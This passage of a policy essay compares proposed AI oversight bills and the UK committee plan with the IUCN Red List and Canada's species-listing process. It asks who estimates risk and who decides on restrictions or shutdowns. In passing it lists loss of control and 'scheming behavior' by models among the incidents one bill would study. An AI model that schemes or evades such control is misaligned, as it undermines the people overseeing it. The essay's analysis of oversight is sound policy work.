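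Anthropic would presumably be subject to its own bill, and it has an interest in limiting who can shut down its models. As Baker Botts describes it, the draft would apparently require a court order for a shutdown like the summer's. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's interest does not necessarily make these provisions bad. A judge is more independent of both the company and the White House than any decision-maker in the other American plans, and would normally have to give reasons.

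The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would not involve a judge. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could act faster, but would both decide that the risk was intolerable and impose the restriction.

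### Release conditional on the NSA's recommendations

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how the bill would make the review in Trump's order compulsory. The Department of Commerce would write regulations for covered models, in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and others. Before a model's first release and after any substantial modification, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

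The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. Under the Gottheimer bill, the assessor's recommendation would therefore effectively be the decision, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far, the decider may reject it. For example, the European scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model, but the Commission can close the matter.

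Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into one in five hospital networks in a test, and recommends that the developer reduce this to one in a hundred. The one-in-five figure is a finding, but the one-in-a-hundred target is a judgement about how much danger to hospitals is acceptable, and engineers at an intelligence agency have no special authority to make it. Commerce could solve this by writing a limit into its regulations, which would at least be public. The NSA would then report whether the model met the limit and, if not, what changes might bring it within the limit.

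Gottheimer favours using the NSA because, he argues, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for having the NSA do the assessment, but a weaker one for letting it make the decision, since it could pass a classified finding to someone else with a clearance.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, and De Mooy recommends something similar, but it also means that a model could be released before its safety review is finished because the agency is short of staff. OpenAI, with its own experts and complete access, took 25 days to confirm a Critical rating for Astra after announcing that it could not rule one out. An agency reviewing an unfamiliar model, perhaps with several others in the queue, could easily need more than 60 days.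 The bill is therefore strict only about models that the NSA has finished reviewing, and a developer could release a model even if an unfinished review had already found something alarming.

### A definition that Congress must approve

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different division of labour a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and face steep daily fines if they released a model without complying.

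The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which normally requires a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. This is the clearest separation of roles in any of the American plans, because the department that tests the models could not by itself change which models it tests.

Changing the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is also likely to be slow. If training became ten times more efficient, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that used to take 2 × 10²⁶, but it would remain outside the programme until Congress acted. The European Commission can change its threshold unless another body objects, whereas the bill's threshold would remain in force if the two chambers disagreed or did not take up the question.

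The bill gives Congress control over who must take the tests, which is a separate decision from how much risk is acceptable. The department would study the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" by a model, and serious erosion of civil liberties or economic competition. Studying likelihood brings this programme closer to a true risk estimate than the NSA's tests of ability. But Biometric Update reports that companies must take part in the programme to release a model, and mentions no result that would count as failing. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, might come later. That order has some merit because Congress would have test results before it chose a limit, but companies would keep releasing models in the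 meantime.

### Ministers, testers and a separate regulator

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a more complete separation. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers would inform those decisions.

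Britain already has a capable assessor, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023. The committee praises its work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. It relies on voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if its findings differ from the company's. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers assured the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company applies its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

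The committee wants ministers to set the limits, AISI to provide technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and submit to a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially. The committee also says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when someone breaches them.

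The Red Book committee rejected a similar institutional split in 1983, partly because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. The case for a split is stronger in Britain in some respects. AISI is already a separate body, so nobody would have to move its scientists. It also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and they might be less open with its testers if the same people could ban their products. A regulator with legal powers to obtain models would reduce that reliance, and AISI could stay out of enforcement.

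The other objection from 1983 still applies. AISI's evidence would depend on choices that look technical, such as whether to count a refusal as a failure or how long to spend trying to defeat a safeguard. If AISI made these choices cautiously, a minister who had accepted a 1% risk might unknowingly enforce a limit of 0.1%. Ministers would need to approve the main assumptions as well as the final threshold, or at least see the results under several sets of assumptions.

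Ministers are a defensible choice for setting the risk limit because voters can remove them. But they also want investment, and the committee hopes that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A published limit would make it harder for a minister to relax the standard for a favoured company. Britain also has limited leverage, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop a foreign company from publishing the weights for anyone to download.

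Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international safeguards to MPs on 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point' Before Manchester G20*: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. None of the four safeguards contains a limit, but ministers could choose one in that committee.

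### Who does what, and where the plans stand

Trump's order is the only one of the six plans in effect. Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the November midterm elections, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier models, though a Republican president makes the scope and timing uncertain. American bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the two introduced bills below pass first, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act for the new majority, possibly without its Republican author.

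| Plan | Who estimates | Who draws the line | Who decides about a model | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies, through classified tests | Director of the NSA | The NSA director designates it; the developer decides on release | In effect; officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, with examiners inside companies | The same agencies | Unspecified | Proposal without a named sponsor |
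| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and registered outside evaluators | Congress, through the cut-offs in the bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Commerce Department, for which models are covered | The NSA, through its recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Introduced on 10 November and referred to two House committees |
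| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Congress, for which models are covered | The developer, once it has complied with the testing programme | Proposed in 2025; not enacted |
| *Guardrails for growth* | AISI, with independent checks of developers' claims | Ministers, accountable to Parliament | A new statutory regulator | Recommendations to the government, published on 18 November |

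## The IUCN Red List of threatened species

The AI schemes described so far sort models to decide what developers must do about them. The Red List of Threatened Species sorts animals, plants and fungi by how likely they are to go extinct, and does not by itself require anyone to act. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, began publishing such lists in the 1960s. The Red List is a useful test of whether a classification can estimate risk without also prescribing a response.

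The early categories were fairly subjective. In 1991 the biologists Georgina Mace and Russell Lande proposed numerical criteria, which hundreds of specialists then reviewed and tested. IUCN adopted a version in 1994 and revised it in 2001, after complaints that it worked badly for commercially fished species. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors had classified 172,620 species by 2025 and found 48,646 (28%) to be threatened.

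### Categories and criteria

The current standard, published by IUCN (2012), has nine categories. Extinct and Extinct in the Wild are for species that have died out, either everywhere or only in the wild. Three categories cover "threatened" species: Critically Endangered, Endangered and Vulnerable. Species that come close to qualifying as threatened are Near Threatened, and widespread, abundant ones are usually Least Concern. The last two, Data Deficient and Not Evaluated, do not indicate a level of risk.

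A species is threatened if it meets any one of five criteria.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | At least 80% | At least 50% | At least 30% |
| B. Small range (extent of occurrence) | Under 100 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 20,000 km² |
| C. Small and declining population (mature individuals) | Under 250 | Under 2,500 | Under 10,000 |
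| D. Very small population (mature individuals) | Under 50 | Under 250 | Under 1,000 |
| E. Probability of extinction in the wild | At least 50% within 10 years or three generations | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations | At least 10% within 100 years |

Under criterion E, the longer of the two periods applies, up to a maximum of 100 years. The percentages in criterion A rise to 90, 70 and 50 if the causes of a past decline are reversible, understood and no longer operating. Criterion B requires a small range and at least two of three warning signs: severe fragmentation or very few locations, continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations. Criterion C has extra conditions on the speed of the decline or how the population is divided.

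Assessors check a species against every criterion they have data for and use the most serious result. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to an emergency doctor treating the worst symptom instead of averaging them all.

Only criterion E states a risk directly, as the probability of a defined harm within a defined period. The harm is always extinction, so assessors don't have to compare the severity of different harms, as they would if they were combining the risks of cyberattacks and epidemics. Criteria A to D rely on symptoms of risk, such as a small or shrinking population, much as AI developers rely on capabilities. These symptoms are better proxies for risk than capabilities are, because population biology explains why such populations tend to die out.

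But most listings depend on the proxies, because criterion E needs more data and analysis than most species have received. Assessors use criterion B most often. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) cite some studies that found criteria A to D more cautious than E, and others that found them not very cautious when data were scarce. A species listed as Endangered for its small range may therefore have a chance of extinction well above or below 20%.

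### An invented bird

Suppose a forest bird has a generation length of six years. Three generations take 18 years, which is longer than 10, so assessors measure its decline over that period. They estimate from counts of singing males that the number of mature individuals fell from 40,000 to 22,000, a decline of 45%. Loggers are still cutting down the forest, so the percentages in the table apply. The surveys covered only part of the forest, and the 90% confidence interval for the decline runs from 35% to 56%.

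Only criterion A can apply, because the bird is too numerous for criteria C and D, its range is too large for B, and nobody has built the population model that E requires. The best estimate, a 45% decline, makes the bird Vulnerable, but the interval extends past 50%, so the bird could be Endangered.

The assessors now have to choose how to treat extreme values, which IUCN calls "dispute tolerance", and how cautious to be. If one surveyor believes the decline was 82%, including that figure would make even Critically Endangered possible. IUCN recommends including the whole range in most cases, but allows assessors to drop a figure that reflects someone's bias instead of real uncertainty in the data. Suppose the assessors find that this surveyor visited only the most heavily logged valley, and they drop the figure.

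The second choice is "risk tolerance". An assessor with a precautionary attitude classifies a species as threatened unless it very probably is not threatened, while one with an evidentiary attitude does so only on strong evidence. IUCN wants assessors to be "precautionary but realistic", and suggests a risk tolerance of perhaps 0.40 to 0.49, slightly more cautious than the midpoint of 0.5.

IUCN's software applies this setting through fuzzy arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges. In a simplified version, 0 means using the worst end of the interval and 1 the best, so a tolerance of 0.45 gives a decline of 56 − 0.45 × (56 − 35), or about 47%, which would make the bird Vulnerable. But IUCN also advises that when plausible values cover two threatened categories, a precautionary assessor should choose the higher one, which would make the bird Endangered. Two careful assessors could therefore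 follow different parts of the same advice and choose different categories.

If the assessors choose Endangered for this species, its Red List entry reads "EN A2b". The code means that the species is Endangered because an index of abundance shows a past decline whose causes may be continuing. The supporting documents should give the full range, Vulnerable to Endangered, and explain the assessors' attitude to risk, neither of which appears in the category itself.

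If the bird's numbers later recover, it must stay below the Endangered cut-offs for five years before assessors can move it to a lower-risk category. They can correct a mistake immediately, and should move a species to a higher-risk category without delay. They must also record the reason for each change, so that readers can tell whether the danger changed or only the assessment of it. The code "Genuine" means that the species' situation changed enough by itself to cross a cut-off. Other codes cover new information, errors, revised criteria and changes in the assessors' own attitude to risk.

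### Data Deficient

Assessors use Data Deficient when the data are so uncertain that any category is plausible. A second bird might be known only from one museum specimen, with no record of where someone caught it. Nobody could then say whether the species is abundant or extinct. But if the specimen's label showed that it came from a small valley that loggers had since cleared, and nobody had seen the bird for decades, assessors could justify a threatened category without a population count.

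IUCN discourages liberal use of the Data Deficient category, because assessors can often infer a threat from what is happening to a species' habitat. It also warns against treating Data Deficient species as safe, and suggests that they may deserve as much attention as threatened species until someone can assess them. IUCN acknowledges in its guidelines that, in practice, they may be less obvious targets for conservation.

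The share of species in this category rose at first but has fallen over the past decade. Akçakaya and colleagues think better data and clearer guidance probably explain the fall.

None of the AI schemes described so far has a comparable tier, so a developer that cannot tell how dangerous its model is must choose between a high tier and a low one.

### Assessors, reviewers and petitions

Thousands of scientists, most of them unpaid, contribute to the Red List. Under the rules of procedure for 2017–2020 (IUCN, 2016), contributors supply data, assessors apply the criteria, and at least one reviewer who did neither must agree with the result. A Red List Authority, usually a group of specialists such as the Cat Specialist Group, then approves the assessment, and IUCN's central Red List Unit makes the final checks before publication. Assessors and reviewers must declare conflicts of interest.

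Someone who disputes a listing can petition against it. The coordinator of the responsible authority sets up a process for handling the petition and must accept the arbitrating committee's decision. This committee had seven members and also wrote the guidelines for applying the criteria, according to the *2023 Report of the Standards and Petitions Committee* (Akçakaya, 2024). The same people therefore interpret the rules and settle disputes about them. OpenAI has a similar dual role under its own framework, but a company selling a model has much more to gain from a particular outcome than a committee of volunteers does.

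A logging company could have a strong commercial reason to contest the invented bird's category. It would presumably have to dispute the size of the decline, since IUCN doesn't let a species' economic importance or the cost of saving it influence how cautious assessors are.

### Consistency and accuracy

The criteria are numerical, but people have to estimate the numbers. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a test in which the ecologist David Keith and others paired extinct species with related species that are still alive. Assessors applied the criteria using only data from before the extinctions. They correctly put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the surviving ones in low-threat categories.

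However, individual assessors' results varied widely because they interpreted the same evidence differently when estimating, for example, population size. Akçakaya and colleagues conclude that assessors need good guidelines and training. The result also suggests that the Red List is better at separating species in serious danger from safe ones than at deciding between neighbouring categories. If a law protects only Endangered species, the invented bird's protection could depend on who assessed it.

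Checking whether the categories predict extinction is difficult because a Critically Endangered species that survives may have been misclassified, or people may have saved it because it was listed. Researchers have therefore tested the criteria on historical cases and in simulations. One study found that the passenger pigeon would have met the criteria for a threatened species long before it died out in the wild at the end of the nineteenth century. In simulations of animal populations, species also met the criteria long before they went extinct.

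Some critics also point out that nobody has population figures for most fish, invertebrates and plants. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that a species needs to meet only one criterion, and that criterion B can be assessed from maps of where the species lives. Other critics want to add measures of genetic diversity. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that the criteria already capture much of the danger from genetic loss, because that loss eventually shows up in population size and other measurements.

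A third complaint is that a species can be listed as Least Concern even though people wiped it out across much of its former range. This can happen because criterion A counts past declines only over the last three generations or 10 years, whichever is longer. Akçakaya and colleagues answer that the Red List measures the current risk of extinction, and that IUCN has a separate measure, the Green Status of Species, for how far a species is from full recovery.

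These replies are mostly persuasive, but most of the review's 26 authors belong to the IUCN commission that runs the assessments, and Akçakaya has chaired the committee that rules on petitions. The review claims that no other method is as well supported or works for as many kinds of species. An independent test of how often two teams put the same species in the same category would be stronger evidence than agreement among people who use the system.

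### Why a category is not a priority

IUCN says a category is an assessment of extinction risk under current circumstances and isn't enough to decide which species to help first. That decision also depends on cost, logistics and the chance of success. Suppose one frog is Critically Endangered because of a disease that nobody can treat, and another is Vulnerable because a farmer plans to drain its main pond. A charity with $50,000 might reasonably buy the pond, even though the first frog is at higher risk of extinction.

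"Current circumstances" include any conservation already under way. A bird species can be listed as Least Concern even if it would quickly decline without guards to keep poachers away. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, disregards containment when it assigns its nuclear categories. Until 2022, IUCN allowed assessors to list some species as Near Threatened because they depended on conservation. It ended this practice because a species at any level of risk may depend on conservation.

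Conservationists sometimes object when a species moves to a lower-risk category, because they fear that protection or funding will end. Their fear is reasonable if funders treat the list as a ranking. The same fear could tempt an assessor who cares about a species to leave it in a high-risk category for too long, which is one reason to have a separate reviewer.

Governments use the categories for legal purposes despite IUCN's warning. More than 100 countries have published national Red Lists, many of them using IUCN's criteria, and governments have used the data to help decide which species to protect by law. Canada, for example, assesses species with an adapted version of the criteria. Red List data also inform proposals to change the lists of species covered by the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). Legal uses were foreseen. A CITES background document records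 that participants at an early workshop on the criteria discussed how to use threatened species lists in legislation.

Each government still decides how to respond to a category in its own territory. One might ban hunting of every Endangered species, while another might only pay for further surveys.

### Where values enter

IUCN presents its cut-offs as judgements rather than scientific findings. The 2012 standard says that "no formal justification for these values exists" beyond wide consultation and a general judgement that they are appropriate. The later guidelines argue that the cut-offs have to be subjective, because extinction risk is continuous and somebody must divide it into categories.

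IUCN gives practical reasons for its thresholds. It wanted a useful share of species in each category, since a list that classed nearly every species as Critically Endangered would help nobody. It set the highest decline threshold in criterion A at 90% because a species might go extinct before assessors could confirm a decline much closer to 100%. It raised the lowest threshold from 20% to 30% to avoid mistaking ordinary fluctuations for declines.

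IUCN set the cut-offs to produce an informative list, not to define how much extinction risk is acceptable. It did not decide that a 9% chance of extinction within a century is tolerable and an 11% chance is not. But if a government automatically protects only the species that reach the Vulnerable threshold, it is using that threshold to decide how much risk to accept.

The time horizons have a less visible effect. Suppose a species' chance of extinction is the same every year. Criterion E's cut-off for Critically Endangered is a 50% chance of extinction within 10 years for a species with a generation length of three years or less, which is equivalent to about 6.7% a year. For a species with a generation length of 25 years, the period is 75 years, so the cut-off is equivalent to about 0.9% a year, roughly a seventh of the risk required for the shorter-lived species.

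Akçakaya and colleagues argue on biological grounds against critics who want criterion A to measure declines over a fixed period. They say that long-lived species recover more slowly, so a fixed period would understate the danger to them. But how far ahead to look also depends on how much people care about distant losses. IUCN limits forecasts to 100 years partly because it doubts that anyone can predict further ahead with enough certainty. The limit also means that a species likely to disappear in 150 years may count as safe today.

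Precaution affects the classification most directly. IUCN acknowledges that attitudes to risk are subjective and reflect the assessors' values. Other institutions can choose their own risk tolerance, but IUCN wants a single one for the global list that reflects its own values. A beetle should get the same benefit of the doubt as a tiger, even if people would pay much more to save the tiger. This makes the categories comparable across species, but they still depend on IUCN's values. A more cautious approach would miss fewer species in danger but raise more false alarms. This is the problem of inductive risk, which a later section examines.

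The organisation would also make it difficult to change the criteria. Akçakaya and colleagues expect anyone proposing a major change to show both a causal and a statistical link with extinction, to weigh missed threatened species against false alarms, and to keep the overall level of risk in each category roughly constant. The categories and cut-offs have stayed the same since 2001, although IUCN has updated the guidelines 16 times.

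A government that uses the list adopts IUCN's caution as well as its evidence. If assessors call the invented bird Endangered because they cannot rule out a decline of more than 50%, and the government then adds its own safety margin, it allows for the same uncertainty twice. It can avoid this by reading the range of estimates in the supporting documents before deciding how cautious its own law should be.

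## Canada's Species at Risk Act

Under Canada's *Species at Risk Act* (2002), an independent committee of experts assesses how much danger a species is in, and the federal cabinet then decides whether to add it to the legal list of species at risk. The cabinet may refuse because protection would cost too much, but the minister has to publish the reasons, and the experts' assessment stays on the public record. The *Species at Risk Act Annual Report to Parliament for 2021* explains that this division lets scientists and holders of Indigenous knowledge assess species independently, while elected officials make the decisions that affect Canadians.

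None of the AI schemes described so far separates the scientific estimate from the policy decision as clearly as the Act does. The British committee's plan for AISI and ministers comes closest. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to classify AI systems by a procedure modelled on species listing.

### How COSEWIC assesses a species

The Committee on the Status of Endangered Wildlife in Canada (COSEWIC) has assessed species since 1977, and the Act gave it a legal role. The environment minister appoints its members for renewable terms of up to four years. They need expertise in a field such as population dynamics or genetics, or in community or Aboriginal traditional knowledge of conservation. Membership does not make them civil servants, and the Act requires them to exercise independent judgement.

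Each assessment starts with a status report, which COSEWIC commissions or receives from an applicant. COSEWIC then has a year to classify the species as extinct, extirpated (gone from the wild in Canada but surviving elsewhere), endangered, threatened or of special concern. It can also find that the species is not at risk, or that it lacks the information to decide. It must give reasons and must review every species at risk at least once a decade. COSEWIC says it does not consider political, social or economic factors, and that the government must analyse the effects of legal protection.

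COSEWIC also develops the criteria for its categories and recommends them to the minister. Since 2000 it has used a modified version of the IUCN criteria. Neither version defines how much danger justifies the cost of protection, so the cabinet decides that case by case.

In practice, COSEWIC depends on the government for money and data. *The Canadian Species at Risk Act at 20* (2025), whose author co-chairs COSEWIC's subcommittee on freshwater fish, reports that an annual budget of C$1.2–1.9 million pays for 50 to 60 assessments. COSEWIC had assessed 869 species by October 2023, so reviewing each one every ten years would take about 87 assessments a year, not counting new species.

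For marine species, COSEWIC gets most of its data from Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the department that manages fishing and also advises on whether to list fish. *Protecting Aquatic Species at Risk* (2022), an audit by the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, found that the department had published no scientific reports on 13 of the 15 data-deficient marine species under its direct responsibility. The cabinet can't list a species that COSEWIC has called data-deficient, so if the department doesn't study a fish, it may never have to advise on protecting it. The department may have had other priorities, but its choices about what to study still affect what COSEWIC's independent experts can conclude.

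### From assessment to decision

The minister has 90 days after receiving an assessment to publish a response. The listing decision belongs to the Governor in Council, which is formally the Governor General acting on the cabinet's advice. Within nine months of receiving the assessment, the cabinet may, on the minister's recommendation:

- accept the assessment and list the species;
- decide not to list it;
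- send the assessment back to COSEWIC for more information or further consideration.

The minister must publish reasons for a refusal or a referral. If the cabinet does none of these things within nine months, the minister must list the species in the category COSEWIC chose. This default is unusual because normally nothing happens when a cabinet fails to act.

Before making a recommendation, the minister must consider COSEWIC's assessment and consult the other responsible ministers. If a land claims agreement gives a wildlife management board authority over an area where the species is found, the minister must also consult that board. Officials also prepare an impact statement on the social, economic and environmental effects of listing. The Act doesn't say how the cabinet should weigh these effects.

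The Act has a quicker route for emergencies. A minister who believes that a species faces an imminent threat to its survival must recommend listing it as endangered, even without an assessment from COSEWIC, but the cabinet still decides whether to list it.

Anyone who kills a protected animal without a permit can face a steep fine. The government must write a recovery strategy within one year for an endangered species and two years for a threatened one. The federal government is responsible for aquatic species and most migratory birds. For most other species, the Act applies mainly on federal land, which makes up about 4% of the country outside the northern territories. Listing a fish can therefore close a fishery, while listing a plant may cost the federal government little.

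### When the nine months begin

The Act starts the nine-month limit when the cabinet receives the assessment, but it doesn't say who must send it or when. According to lawyers for the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations (2018), a parliamentary committee that reviews government orders, the minister therefore typically keeps the assessment for years while officials consult provinces, Indigenous peoples, wildlife boards and others. Once the minister sends it on, the cabinet issues an order acknowledging receipt, and the government counts nine months from that order.

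Suppose COSEWIC gives the minister an assessment on 1 October 2020, and the minister sends it to the cabinet on 1 October 2024. The government's deadline is then 1 July 2025. If the nine months began when the minister received the assessment, the default would apply from 1 July 2021. If the minister never sends the assessment to the cabinet, there is no deadline.

The committee's lawyers had examined five orders that together added 56 species to the list.

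| Step | Limit in the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minister publishes a response | 90 days after receiving the assessment | Took 10 months on average for 27 species and just over a year for the other 29 |
| Minister sends the assessment to the cabinet | None | Typically took years |
| Cabinet decides | Nine months after receiving the assessment | Decided 6.5 years after the assessment on average for the 27 species, and five years after it for the 29 |
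| Minister lists the species if the cabinet has not acted | Once the nine months have passed | Has never happened |

The quickest of the 56 decisions took three years and the slowest almost 13. All of these species were eventually listed, so the figures leave out any that were still waiting.

The Government of Canada's *Timeline for amendments to Schedule 1 of the Species at Risk Act* defends the government's practice on the grounds that the Act doesn't specify when the cabinet receives an assessment, so someone has to set the date. The consultations also take time, and the Act requires some of them. The COSEWIC co-chair calls the practice a loophole but also considers nine months unrealistic at current funding.

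The lawyers replied that nothing in the Act authorises the orders acknowledging receipt. The regulation the department cited only allows an official to publish documents of public interest. One of the lawyers said ministers "never miss the nine-month time frame because they control when it starts". The parliamentary committee had already concluded in 2008 that Parliament wanted a decision within a fixed period but had left an "unintended gap" in the law.

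A senator then asked whether the overdue species might already be on the list by law. The lawyer answered that someone could argue this in court, but that the Act gives no starting date. The committee agreed to write to the departments and to other parliamentary committees. The version of the Act in force in November 2025 still gave no starting date.

Under the government's own targets, the cabinet should decide within 24 months for land species and 36 months for aquatic species that need long consultations. If the minister is late in sending an assessment to the cabinet, the government is supposed to publish an explanation within a month. The 2022 audit found that the government had completed the process for only five of the 44 aquatic species due by then under these targets.

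### Which species the cabinet refused

*Biases in legal listing under Canadian endangered species legislation* (Mooers, Prugh and colleagues, 2007) examined 186 species that COSEWIC had recommended for listing by August 2006 (counting subspecies and separate populations as species). The cabinet listed 156 of them (84%), refused 21 and sent nine back. The listing rate varied greatly between groups of species.

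| Group | Recommended | Listed | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians and reptiles | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Birds | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Plants, including mosses and lichens | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| Invertebrates | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| Freshwater fish | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Marine mammals | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Land mammals | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Marine fish | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The cabinet listed 27 of the 29 fish and mammal species that people did not harvest, but only five of the 29 that they did harvest. The one marine fish it listed was the green sturgeon, which tastes unpleasant, according to COSEWIC, and has no commercial fishery.

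The cabinet was also less likely to list northern species. It listed five of 18, compared with 151 of 168 elsewhere, and none of the ten found in Nunavut, the Arctic territory where most people are Inuit. The government said it had not listed northern mammals because it needed to consult wildlife management boards further, especially Nunavut's. Mooers and colleagues object that COSEWIC already consults the boards before each assessment, and that the Act sets no time limit for consulting them again. The delay also kept grizzly bears, polar bears and wolverines off the list in the rest of Canada.

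The numbers are small, and the explanations overlap because most marine fish are under the same federal department and many northern mammals are both harvested and subject to the boards' authority. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Hutchings, chaired COSEWIC by 2008, so he was not a neutral observer of how the cabinet treated its advice. But the gap between harvested and unharvested species is far too large to be chance, and later work found the same pattern.

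*Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* (2021) describes a 2009 follow-up study by Findlay and others, who noted that the government often cited social and economic effects when it refused to list marine species. They added 16 species to the sample, considered more possible explanations, and found that the cabinet was less likely to list a species if people harvested it, if it lived in the north or if Fisheries and Oceans was responsible for it. The cabinet was also less likely to list species found mostly or entirely in Canada, which is troubling because no other country can save them. The team's statistical model correctly predicted more than 90% of 50 new decisions. A few facts unrelated to extinction risk were therefore enough to forecast most of the decisions, although this doesn't show what ministers were thinking.

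The problem persisted as the government gained experience. *Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* cites a 2019 study by Creighton and Bennett in which 28.4% of the species COSEWIC had recommended were not on the list. The figure in the 2007 sample was 16%, though the two samples may not be directly comparable.

### The porbeagle shark

In 2004, COSEWIC assessed the porbeagle, a shark that Canadian boats fished in the Atlantic, as endangered. Its numbers had fallen by nearly 90%, and Mooers and colleagues note that its biology also put it at high risk of extinction.

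Fisheries and Oceans then estimated that listing the shark would cost the fishing industry between C$865,000 and C$1.82 million over 20 years, or roughly C$43,000 to C$91,000 a year. Only one or two fishers depended on the shark for their living. In the worst case, eight people would lose their jobs and one community's economy would shrink by 2%.

In 2006 the cabinet decided not to list the porbeagle. Mooers and colleagues thought the economic case against listing it was so weak that they inferred an unwritten policy of never listing a marine fish with any commercial value. No minister had announced such a policy.

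The economic analysis was also one-sided. Mooers and colleagues say that officials routinely put a figure on the benefits of fishing but not on the benefits of recovery. Canada had about 33 million people at the time, so even the highest cost estimate came to less than six cents per person over 20 years. Surveys of how much people would pay to save a shark they will never see are unreliable, but their error would have to be very large for the true figure to be below six cents.

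A species that the government refuses to list can still get some protection. Fisheries and Oceans can restrict fishing under the Fisheries Act, and it may prefer a lower quota to a ban that puts people out of work. This is a reasonable argument for weighing costs, but it would be more convincing if the government said how large a cost justifies a refusal. The COSEWIC co-chair writes that the government typically explains such refusals only vaguely, and that no independent body reviews the social and economic reasoning. Readers can therefore check COSEWIC's claim that the porbeagle was endangered, but they have no stated acceptance criterion for checking the cabinet's decision.

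### Delay without a refusal

By the 2022 audit, 85 of 104 marine species at risk were not on the list, compared with 34 of 126 freshwater species. The government had not finally refused to list most of the unlisted species. Fisheries and Oceans had not yet given its advice on 116 of the 230 species, and without that advice the environment minister can't make a recommendation to the cabinet.

The department's policy is to recommend listing unless it has a compelling reason not to. This precautionary rule has no effect while the department gives no advice. The Government of Canada's web summary of *Protecting Aquatic Species at Risk* examines 12 species in more detail. Five had significant commercial value, including Atlantic cod and bluefin tuna, and none of them was on the list. The other seven were all listed. The sample is small and the auditors may not have chosen it at random, but the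 result matches what Mooers and colleagues found 15 years earlier.

In the case of Newfoundland and Labrador cod, a refusal to list the fish was followed by a long delay. Cod numbers collapsed, and the government stopped most fishing for them in 1992. COSEWIC assessed the cod as endangered in 2003, but Fisheries and Oceans advised against listing them in 2006. COSEWIC assessed them as endangered again in 2010. More than a decade later, the auditors found that the department had still not completed its advice on that assessment.

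Delay can also weaken the scientific case. Hutchings told a parliamentary committee in 2008 that the longer a decision takes, the more likely new information is to appear, which gives the cabinet grounds to send the assessment back and delay protection further. The audit reported that of 78 aquatic species that COSEWIC had reassessed, 31 had changed status, 17 to a higher-risk category and 14 to a lower one. A minister who waits long enough may therefore be right to say that an assessment is out of date.

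In September 2026, Nick Murray's *Feds drop plans to skirt species at risk act for major projects* (2026) reported that the government was abandoning a plan to let ministers exempt some projects from the Act's "jeopardy test" of whether a project would endanger a listed species' survival or recovery. The public had sent in more than 26,000 submissions, which overwhelmingly raised concerns about protection for species at risk. Environmental groups said that the government could still bypass the Act in other ways. Yadav's *‘A race to the bottom’* (2026) covered a proposed federal policy that critics expect to weaken protection. In November, SFU News' *Canada’s endangered wildlife left in political limbo, according to new study* (2026) announced research from Simon Fraser University on species that lack legal protection because the government has not acted.

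### Success or failure

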